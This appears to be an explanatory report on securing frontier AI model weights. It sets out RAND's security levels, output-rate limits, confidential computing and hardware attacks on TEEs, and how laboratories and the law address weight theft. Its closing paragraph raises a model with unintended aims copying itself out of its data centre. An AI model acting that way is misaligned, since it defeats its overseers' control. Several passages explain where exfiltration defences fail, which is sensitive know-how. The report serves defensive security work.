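| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic encryption, access control, access logs |
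| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage only on servers, stronger encryption, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's access | A few central copies behind restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
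| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation, or sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |

RAND assigns each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could feasibly use the attack it blocks. It counts an attack as feasible if a single operation has more than a 20% chance of success against a company with ordinary security. This cut-off is fairly generous to the defender, because an attacker with a 20% chance per attempt has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The higher levels partly make up for this by requiring independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

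RAND also lists many more routes to the weights than the Exchange's entry on direct runtime model theft, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It includes query-based extraction too, which the Exchange treats as a separate threat. The experts' opinions on recovering weights through queries ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

RAND is more specific about side channels than the Exchange is. Many experts thought side channels were too slow to leak a frontier model's full weights, but a side channel could leak the short key that decrypts them. A company therefore can't dismiss side channels just because its model is large.

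SL2 requires a company to store weights only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops. RAND does not discuss phone apps here, but it follows that a model shipped to users' phones or cars cannot meet SL2, however well the developer encrypts it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, lists the same rule as a defence against "LLM10: Model Theft". That label comes from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, not from the Exchange.

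### Limiting what leaves the server

At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests three kinds of interface:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes in text and returns text. The review has to be careful. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone could call it once for every weight.
- Researchers run any code they like on the weights, but the system limits how much data comes out.
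- Researchers work freely in a sealed room with no network connection, and no storage devices go in or out.

These three restrictions rule out popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings, because that software needs full access to the weights.

SL4 adds a limit on how fast any data can leave the protected system, enforced by hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. Frontier weights are very large, so a slow connection can give the security team time to notice a theft. At 1 megabyte a second, copying 1 terabyte takes about 11.6 days, compared with 12.5 minutes for a 0.75-gigabyte phone model.

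RAND suggests a limit far below 1 megabyte a second, one that would let out about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes a second, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. But RAND warns that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the model uses 16 bits per weight, a thief who made both reductions would need only 15 months. RAND therefore advises setting such limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their stored size.

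A slow theft matters less if the model is out of date by the time the theft is complete. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could train an equivalent model 15 months later with about a quarter of the original computing power.

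The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic explains some of the disagreement. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, a limit of 1.6 kilobytes a second allows about 400 tokens a second. That would serve 13 users at 30 tokens a second each, far too few for a data centre. RAND allows a company to divide its servers into many protected systems, each with its own limit, but an attacker who broke into 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

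RAND's examples for researchers are also hard to reconcile. RAND suggests limiting total output through the second kind of interface to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, but it also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of up to 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model.

Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND's SL3 allows 100 people to run code with limited output, 50 to use the sealed room and 20 to make copies.

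The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. One of its two options for SL5 is a sealed device that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output the weights, and RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

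### Confidential computing on server GPUs

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights from whoever operates the machine. The server runs the model inside TEEs on its main processor and GPU. Before sending the weights, the owner checks an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. For SL4, RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, keep the decryption key inside and run only audited code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

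RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production on GPUs. Speed is now much less of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same eight-GPU server with protection on and off. Protection reduced how much text the server could produce by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% with standard software. Training slowed by 10% to 13%.

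The difference comes mostly from how the software sends commands to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a single batch, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to check it.

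*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger slowdown on an H200, an older NVIDIA GPU. Protection reduced output by 62.8% when the server handled one request at a time and by 35.0% when it handled 64. This fits the explanation above, since a fixed overhead per command matters less when each command serves more requests. But the two tests used different models, software and chips, so a company should measure the slowdown on its own system.

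The security evidence is less encouraging. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined NVIDIA's design on the H100, a GPU of the same generation as the H200. Much of the design is secret, so they pieced it together from patents, driver code and intercepted traffic. The system encrypted the contents of commands between the processor and the GPU but left most of their metadata readable. An attacker who controls the host machine could see which operations were running and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Transfer times also partly revealed how much data was moving. None of these leaks exposes the weights, but the team could not assess the data path used by CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs rely on, because it is closed.

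Gu and colleagues, who studied the security design, say that the weights have to be readable in GPU memory while the model runs, and that the hardware protects them by blocking access. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, but they are less likely to be right, because they tested only speed and took the security for granted. The difference matters if someone can probe the memory itself, although Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

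The server's main memory is an easier physical target. In late 2025, three research projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, attacked processor TEEs by placing a small device between the processor and a memory module. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the other two teams spent less than $1,000 each. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker watching the traffic can recognise repeated values. WireTap and TEE.fail used this weakness to recover the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected, and a model's owner may then send it the weights. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

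These attacks require access to the server, so they matter most to a company that rents machines and does not fully trust the operator. Because of them, the tested systems also fail RAND's requirement for physical protection. A company that uses these systems for SL4 still needs guards, locked rooms and inspections.

Software administrators can also be a threat. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to enter a protected virtual machine with full privileges. Their system releases decryption keys only to an approved application and disables the tools for copying that application's memory.

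*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) is designed to make stolen memory harder to use. AI software normally stores weights in long, orderly stretches of GPU memory, so someone who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages and adds meaningless traffic to the link between the CPU and the GPU. In the paper's tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, it did not measurably slow their answers.

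Researchers reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours, but could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time when CloakLM was used. However, their attack only tried different page orders until the model gave the right answer. Each page still contains about a million intact 16-bit weights, so if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker could probably find each page's place by comparing it with the public version. This comparison would not work on a frontier model trained from scratch.

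Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and they assume that the server's software is trustworthy. An intruder who controls that software can read the page map and put the pages back in order.

### What laboratories and the law require

Some laboratories have adopted parts of RAND's approach. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described security against non-state attackers, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the company's model weights.

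California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the clause on stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. Signatories are expected to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state groups, a range close to RAND's OC3. The code's measures include encryption, a register of every place where the weights are stored, and, where appropriate, confidential computing.

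There is little public evidence of how secure the laboratories are. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well behind. Thiergart knows the field well as co-lead of a task force working to make SL5 possible for American laboratories, but the estimate was a personal one and is now a year and a half old.

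Thiergart also doubted that government methods would transfer easily to SL5. Security clearances take too long, many key engineers are not US citizens, and strict separation of information would slow research. It was also unclear whether a company could keep offering its model to customers at SL5.

### What the levels leave out

RAND designed its levels to protect the weights, but a thief may also want the techniques used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that these are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Thiergart notes that such a technique may be only a couple of lines of code. An output limit that makes stealing a terabyte of weights take years would let those lines out in under a second.

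AI models may also make RAND's 2024 grading of attackers out of date, because it assumes that skilled attacks need skilled people, time and money. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. Finding a flaw is only one step towards stealing weights. But if attackers can get that skill from a cheap model, a company that chose SL2 because it expected only low-budget attackers may need SL3 or higher.

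RAND's examples of insiders are all people. Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat their own models as possible insiders too, because a model with aims its developers did not intend might try to copy itself out of the data centre.
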